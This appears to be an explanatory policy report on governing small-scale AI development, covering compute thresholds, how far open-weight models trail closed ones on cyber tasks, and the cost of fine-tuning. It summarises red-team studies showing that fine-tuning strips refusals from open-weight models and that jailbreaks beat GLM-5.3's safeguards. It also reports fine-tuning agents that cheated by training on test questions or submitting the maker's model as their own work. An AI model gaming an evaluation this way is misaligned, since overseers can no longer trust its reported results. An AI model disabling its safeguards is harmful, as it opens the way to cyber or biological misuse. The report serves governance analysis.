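# Governing Capable AI Model Development Outside Large Institutions

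## What is small-scale AI development, and why is it hard to govern?

Small-scale AI development is the training or modification of AI models by people without the resources of a large company or a state. A small developer can be an individual, an informal group, an academic team or a small start-up. Their models are mostly general-purpose and can write text and computer code, answer questions or produce images. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system of this kind from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Small developers seldom try this, and usually start from a model that somebody else has paid for and put online.

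Rules for powerful AI have focused on companies that can spend large sums and on the specialised chips they buy in bulk. These rules mostly miss small developers, partly by design.

### How a model is made, and what "open" means

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter, and a large language model has billions of them. In training, a computer shows the network examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The finished weights are a file that holds what the model has learned. Running the model, which specialists call "inference", means computing an answer to a question with the weights unchanged. This takes far less computing than training.

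Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or other data. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but little polish. The developer then fine-tunes it, either by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or by reinforcement learning, where a scoring process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests during this second stage, which is also the one outsiders can most easily repeat, extend or undo. Fine-tuning can require very little data; Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, a technique called distillation.

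Who can do any of this depends on who holds the weights. The maker of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for abuse, block a customer or change the model at any time. Some closed models also allow customers to fine-tune them, but only on the company's machines, where it can monitor the work. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it in private. Open-weight models are not always open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance, carry restrictive licences and come without their training code. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that releasing only the weights shares a model without sharing the capacity to produce it. A small developer can change such a model a great deal but cannot make the next one, so it depends on large companies continuing to give theirs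 away.

### Three routes for a small developer

Modifying a downloaded model is by far the most common route to small-scale AI development. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, were derived from one another. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants. The numbers have since grown quickly. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's own report, gives 151,448 derivatives for the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. These counts overstate the amount of new training, because many entries are compressed or repackaged copies, but they do show how widely people rework and share the models. According to Hugging Face (2026), industry's share of development on the site fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly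 37% in 2025, and models from individuals or from groups with no clear national base make up about half of all downloads.

A developer can also train a model from scratch on chips rented by the hour from a cloud company. The model will be far smaller than a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), but the developer chooses the training data and does not inherit another developer's licence terms or safeguards.

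The remaining route is to pool machines. In decentralised training, many independent contributors train one model together over the internet, sometimes on the graphics cards of ordinary gaming computers. In distributed training, by contrast, one organisation spreads a job over several sites it controls. The difference matters for policy because, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), distributed training is likely to help the leading companies get round limits on electricity supply and so entrench their lead, while decentralised training lets a broader set of people take part. The paper also notes that fine-tuning suits pooled machines particularly well because it can work with limited communication between them. A group can therefore combine routes by downloading a model and fine-tuning it on pooled or rented chips.

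### What small developers contribute, and what can go wrong

Much of this work is useful. Small developers adapt models to minority languages, or to narrow jobs such as legal drafting and medical note-taking. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to an outside company. Open weights also let more researchers study a model, test it for flaws and try out fixes. Bengio and colleagues consider this scrutiny a benefit, but they warn that it makes flaws more likely to be found without guaranteeing that they will be.

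Broader claims for wide access deserve more caution. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, Kembery (2024) objects to the common argument that open models "democratise" AI. Kembery argues that democracy is a way of making decisions, and that a democratic public might well decide to restrict a dangerous tool. People can also benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover without using the model themselves. These objections do not apply to the case for local-language models or outside scrutiny, which depends on what people do with the weights.

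The most discussed risk is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with fraud or a cyberattack can download a model, train away its refusals and run it without a company monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but they are concerned about the motivated few. It is harder to say how much harm a given release adds. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* relies on a 2024 review that found the evidence of marginal risk thin for the most cited kinds of misuse, but that review predates the models now available for download. Bengio and colleagues also see a problem with the measure, because each release may add only a little risk to the one before and the total can still become large.

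A developer who fine-tunes a model can cause harm without intending to, because the new model inherits the original's flaws and may gain others. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes a model that, after training to give insecure coding advice, produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. Because the training material was itself bad, the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. But it suggests that a small team that tests its model only on the intended task could miss changes elsewhere.

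Either kind of harm is worse when nobody can withdraw the model. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. With open weights, a hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but other copies survive on private disks and other sites, and no one can make their owners install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risk crosses borders and the models cannot be recalled. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the damage when one party released a model and another altered it.

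### How much computation a small project uses

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation is a FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains where the six comes from. As a token passes through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four, for a total of six.

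A developer who downloads a model with 32 billion parameters and fine-tunes all of it on 100 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred books, would use 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^8, or about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP. This is roughly 500,000 times less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the European Union's closest scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30% of that in practice. At this rate, the fine-tuning would take about 18 chip-hours. A model of this size does not fit on one chip during full training, so the developer would more likely rent a machine with eight and finish in under two and a half hours. At an early-2024 price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $100. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost around $50 million.

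The rule is approximate because it leaves out the part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) came out 12% to 20% higher for three sizes of Llama 2. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, only the active parameters count. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass to write each answer and another to compare it with a reference model, which raises the rule's multiplier from six to about ten. Corrections of this size don't matter beside a factor of 500,000.

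The sum covers only the small developer's own computation and omits the more important part, which is the computation used to pre-train the model. If the original maker pre-trained the same model on 10 trillion tokens, that company used 100,000 times as much computation, and the small developer got the result free.

### Why governance has centred on computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, algorithm or finished model can make another, whereas chips are physical objects, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. The paper identifies four properties that make computing power suitable for regulation: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. All four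 hold well for a frontier company but much less well for someone running a $100 computing job.

Detection works because large clusters are conspicuous. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a building, a power connection and permits. The eight-chip machine in the example draws about 10 kilowatts, similar to a fast home charger for an electric car. In a commercial data centre, it is one tenant's machine among thousands, and an inspector would have to examine the customer's work to learn that the machine was training a model. Pooled machines don't even have to be in the same building. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes such training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that compute governance relies on. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged training on masses of scattered consumer machines technically infeasible,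 but that judgement is now out of date.

Excluding someone from computing power, by refusing to sell or rent them chips, can stop a project that needs months on thousands of chips. It does little to deter a project that needs eight chips for an afternoon, or one that can run, more slowly and with a smaller model, on a gaming card its owner already has. The hardest part of such a project to produce is the model it starts from, which can be downloaded for free.

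Counting the operations used in training is also of little use for governing small-scale development, although it is still easy to do. Regulators count operations because, among general-purpose models trained from scratch, more computation has tended to mean more capability. But they can learn almost nothing about what a fine-tuned model can do from the computation used to fine-tune it, since nearly all its ability came from the downloaded model. Specialised models can also be highly capable in their domain with relatively little computation. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

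One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over these firms can affect where large shipments of new chips go, but it has little control over chips already in use or consumer graphics cards sold in ordinary shops.

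Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments exclude small-scale computing from oversight, because monitoring it would intrude on people's private lives and burden a great deal of harmless activity. They accepted that, as a result, some risky capabilities will become achievable on what they call "ungovernable" compute.

Kembery uses "Big Compute" for the assumptions behind this approach, which are that dangerous capability requires enormous computation, that only a few visible companies can therefore produce it, and that regulators can see it coming. The dissertation then lists five trends that weaken those assumptions. First, models of a given ability are getting smaller and cheaper to train. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 13. Second, some models stay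 hidden from regulators because they fall below reporting thresholds, their makers fail to report them, or they are in another country. Third, users are getting more out of existing models through prompting and fine-tuning. Fourth, training can be spread across scattered machines. Fifth, more developers are publishing their models' weights. Kembery's technical examples are from 2024, and some are now dated, such as a decentralised marketplace that offered 85 data-centre chips in total. The trends have held up better than the examples.

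Sastry and colleagues anticipated this argument. They replied that the computation needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year, but the computation needed to reach the frontier rises, so the most capable models remain with a few companies that governments can regulate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) disputes how long that will last. Its mathematical model assumes diminishing returns to scale, so the advantage of very large models over "meek" ones shrinks, and limits on total computation may not keep frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous. This conclusion depends on whether returns do diminish.

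The disagreement is partly about whether danger depends on a model's absolute ability or on how far it trails the best models. Absolute ability seems the better guide to misuse by a small developer, because a model that can write working malware can still do so after a stronger one appears. But by then the stronger model may have helped defenders find and fix the security flaws that the malware exploits. Sastry and colleagues urge governments to use the computing power they can govern for this purpose. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly suggests that governments may not need to intervene in pooled training if it lags well behind the frontier and defences are ready in time. The time defenders have depends first on how far the models anyone can download trail the closed ones.

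## How close to the frontier are the models anyone can download?

A fine-tuned model gets nearly all its ability from the weights it started from, so what small developers can do depends mainly on how good the released weights are. The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026, British and American government testers estimated that the leading open-weight models lagged by four to eight months. The estimate varies with the choice of test, and these models are too large for most small developers to run on their own machines.

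### Two government measurements

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the cyberattack skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with those of older closed models. The 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software or breaking cryptography, ranged from ones that need only a general technical background to ones that usually call for ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

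The institute also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, starting with access to the network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even when new.

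Together, these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer range rests on only two models, and AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

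The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar figures by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. To get a single score for each model, CAISI used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

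### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Stronger open-weight models followed within weeks. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

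The average understates the importance of the single complete run, because an attacker can try again. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so ten attempts there took only computing time. In a real company, nine failed break-ins might alert somebody.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks. In September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April but offered only to selected users because of its skill at building exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview built 56,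 according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. On Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 repeated the jump that Mythos Preview had made, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would do this.

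In the same study, simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but outside tests support its finding about capability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better.

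GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 use the same base model of about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so the improvement came mostly from what Z.ai did after pre-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, as part of that work, Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A large gain in a dangerous skill therefore doesn't require a new base model. However, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so its success is weak evidence of what a small group could do with the same weights.

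### Why the lag depends on the test

Estimates of V4-Pro's lag vary with the evaluation. It trailed the frontier by five months on AISI's narrow tasks and by more than seven on the simulated networks. CAISI put its overall lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Some of this comes from tests that have become too easy. Once every good model scores near 100%, a test can no longer separate them. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, in per cent:

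| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |

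GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models in mathematics, but it did only about half as well as they did on PortBench. Averaged over all nine tests in CAISI's full results, GLM-5.2 scores 71% and Mythos Preview 85%, a modest gap that obscures a very large one in exploit development. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found the same problem when it examined Mythos Preview. The model's large advance in cyber ability was clear on harder tests but not on older ones, where models were already scoring close to the maximum.

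GLM-5.3's results also follow this pattern. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives it 60 points on an index that averages many tests, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding and verifying software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind at building exploits (54.4% to 78.0%).

Long tasks widen the gap between models because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 32 steps and one mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 19%. On a test of single steps, the two would look almost equal. In real tasks, a model can often notice a mistake and recover by trying another way, but this ability also varies between models. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because a particular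 step was too hard or because the model lost track over a long attack.

A developer can also tune a model to well-known tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects similar tuning in Kimi K3, which he finds brittle despite its excellent scores. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this is a competitor's impression. But there is some evidence that open-weight models do not trail badly on every long task. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of hard software projects.

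Even with a perfect test, the measured lag in months would change abruptly, because closed models improve in jumps. An open-weight model that falls just short of Mythos Preview matches the closed models of February 2026, while a slightly better one matches those of April. A small gain in ability can therefore cut the lag by two months, and a single closed release can suddenly make every open-weight model look further behind.

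### Safeguards change the comparison

These studies mostly compare what models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. Before measuring the closed models' ability, CAISI switched off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. For someone planning an attack, an open-weight model several months behind may be more useful than a better model that refuses to help.

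The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test, so the comparison between the two is incomplete. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. Anyone running the weights can remove the refusals. The Next Web also mentions hundreds of general-purpose methods for defeating the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their makers can still repair those safeguards.

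### Who can run these models

Downloading the weights costs nothing, but running them takes a great deal of memory. The computer must hold every parameter, even when the model uses only a fraction of them for each token:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have 700 billion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Rounding each parameter to one byte halves this to 700 gigabytes, and CAISI found no significant loss of quality when it tested GLM-5.2 in that form. Rounding to half a byte reduces the size to 350 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing.

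An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the one-byte version fits easily on a rented machine with eight of them. At $5.60 an hour per chip, the early-2024 price of the older H100, the machine would cost about $45 an hour, or a little over $1,000 a day. A start-up or a criminal group with a definite purpose could afford that, but it is expensive for a hobbyist. Kimi K3, which Clark says has 2.8 trillion parameters, would not fit on the same machine even at half a byte per parameter.

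Most users do not need a whole machine, because hosting companies run open-weight models for many customers at once and charge by the token. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempted attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Customers give up some privacy, since the host can watch for abuse and close their accounts. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects an underground hosting market to remove that obstacle, much as criminals already buy malware and stolen passwords from specialists. If so, an attacker would need neither the hardware nor the skill to set it up.

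Someone who wants to work entirely at home has to accept a weaker model or a very slow one. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. Even the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, would need 160 gigabytes. Software can move part of a large model into a computer's ordinary memory, but this slows the output sharply. At ten tokens a second, producing 100 million tokens would take almost four months. A long attack run includes a lot of input, which a model processes faster than it generates output, but the run would still be impractical at that speed.

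It is less certain how much weaker the home-sized models are. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The estimate also predates Mythos Preview and measures general ability, so it is a poor guide to when a gaming card could run a model that builds exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does. Changing a model's weights usually takes more memory than running it, so developers with little hardware have even more reason to use the smaller models.

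## How much can a small group change a model by fine-tuning it?

For a few hundred dollars or less, a small group can fine-tune a model for a specialised job or raise its scores on one kind of problem. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Giving a model a dangerous ability it lacked is much harder, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI tried this in 2025 on one of its own open-weight models and gained little, but a year later Z.ai more than doubled a model's score at building exploits without changing the base model.

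### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts and good answers to them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each answer more likely given the matching prompt. A narrow job may need only about a thousand examples, while a general assistant may need several hundred thousand. Generating the examples with a stronger model, which is called distillation, costs far less than paying people to write them.

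Memory is usually a bigger obstacle than computation. In the common set-up, the computer needs about 16 bytes for every parameter it trains, because it stores the weight, the latest correction to it, and a running record of past corrections. Training every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 512 gigabytes, most of the memory in an eight-chip machine.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. The developer freezes the model's original weights and trains a small correction to each of the large tables of numbers, or matrices, that hold them:

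W′ = W + BA

Here W is a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, to be far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the computer can add the two, but it has only r × (d + k) numbers to learn instead of d × k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 32:

full training: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

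LoRA: 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers

LoRA thus trains 1/64 as many numbers, but the correction can shift the output of that matrix in at most 32 independent directions. This is often enough for a narrow task.

The developer doesn't need to keep a record of corrections for the frozen weights, and can round them to save more memory. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a three-billion-parameter Llama model this way, with each frozen parameter stored in half a byte and the number of trainable parameters equal to less than 3% of the model's total. Rounded the same way, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up half the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card, which leaves the other half for the correction and for training on fairly short texts.

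Fine-tuning costs little in practice. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for models that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. The whole project, including pilot runs and follow-up experiments, took 109 hours on rented gaming graphics cards and cost $88.60.

### Training on automatic scores

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but no written answers to copy. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training therefore weights each correct answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight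 answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally, and only where answers are quick and easy to check. This includes arithmetic and coding, where a program can check a sum or run the code in seconds, but not laboratory procedures, because a program cannot check whether they would work.

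LoRA suits reinforcement learning well. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites work in which it matched full fine-tuning even at very low ranks. One explanation is that reinforcement learning makes changes simple enough for a small correction to represent. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes training this way on a single 48-gigabyte GPU for a few dollars.

In early 2025, several university groups made news by reproducing, at similar prices, parts of what the first reasoning models could do. (A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers.) Berkeley researchers built Sky-T1 for under $450 by training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. TinyZero, another Berkeley project, spent under $30 on reinforcement learning that taught a three-billion-parameter model to check and correct itself in a number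 game. The Stanford-led s1 project trained a model on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. All three projects started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Sky-T1 and s1 also trained on reasoning written by an existing model, so the low prices covered only the last step of development.

### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

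Much of the remaining cost is skilled labor. According to *FT-Dojo*, a set of 13 specialist fine-tuning tasks for AI agents, a practitioner has to select and clean the data, configure the training, and repeatedly work out why the model still fails. During 2026, agents became able to do a good part of this work.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a small pre-trained model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise its score on a chosen test. They used four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools. Each run cost up to about $30 in chip time. The agents received no training code or data and had to find or write their own. In March, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the official versions from the models' makers averaged 51.1%. Later agents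 closed more than half of that gap:

| Fine-tuned by | Average score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | Z.ai's model card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.8 | Z.ai's model card |
| The models' makers | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

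*TrainExplorer* (2026) presents software that gives an agent a library of over 300 research papers and makes it change one part of its training recipe at a time. This raised GLM-5.2's score by about seven points. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, so a group can also run its fine-tuning agent without a company watching.

Agents do best when the target is narrow. In Rank and colleagues' tests, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could focus on that test, while Google had to make its version useful for many other things. Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or submitting the maker's finished model as their own work. The researchers used a second AI model to detect this, but a small group that doesn't check might trust a meaningless score.

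In a larger experiment published in October, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents turned Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw Alibaba model, into a general assistant. Each agent had eight chips and public data, and people gave no research advice. After 104 hours, the resulting model averaged 48.2 on a six-part test that the agents had never seen, up from 9.2. Alibaba's own assistant version of the same model scored 47.9, a difference well within the margin of error. The campaign cost about $11,800, including only $1,074 for the agents themselves. On the test that the agents could see, the first $2,400 raised the score from 16 to about 60, while the last six points cost about $8,000.

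The averages were equal, but the agents' model was better at tasks with many steps and clearly worse at logic and mathematics. Alibaba's separate reasoning version scored 63.0. The agents also relied on public training data, much of which its publishers had produced with stronger models. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents looked for badly formatted or overlong examples but rarely checked whether the answers were right. Still, a few people with $12,000 can now get roughly the result that a large company's fine-tuning team achieved in July 2025 on a model of this size.

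### Do a model's safeguards survive?

The easiest way to get a model to help with something harmful is to make it stop refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards on 21 open-weight models and found that none held up when someone altered the model. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and usefully the model answered harmful requests. It counted only alterations that lowered the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. Alterations within that limit pushed all 21 models above 0.74, including five whose makers had added training meant to resist tampering.

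These are worst cases, since the researchers kept the most harmful result from many trials on each model. Without the limit on lost ability, some models complied with almost anything but were too damaged to give much practical help, so a low refusal rate alone does not prove that a model is dangerous. Most of the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, though the team also tried some with 32 and 70 billion.

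The University of Waterloo, which co-led the study, publicised it in August 2026 in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. In that article, Rambhatla, one of the researchers, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" and says closed models may share the weakness. The study is therefore better read as evidence that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public than as an argument against publishing them.

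Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

OpenAI got a similar result with a larger model, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training, done shortly before the model's release, cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, while its score on a hard science test held steady. The paper also points out that people have already put "uncensored" versions of many other models online, so a user may not need to train anything.

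### OpenAI's attempt to make a model more dangerous

Removing refusals only exposes what a model can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also wanted to know how much dangerous ability a skilled outsider could add. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement learning tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then simulated the attack themselves, using OpenAI's training software.

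For biology, they trained the model to answer expert questions while searching the web. The training data combined public question sets with OpenAI's private data, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

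Fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it knew more or searched better. It still scored below o3 on three of four biology tests and beat it by one point on the fourth. It was also still worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but by small margins. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

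The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and browse the web, except for sites that published solutions. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and o3 scored higher. On five simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. Training on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model did not help either.

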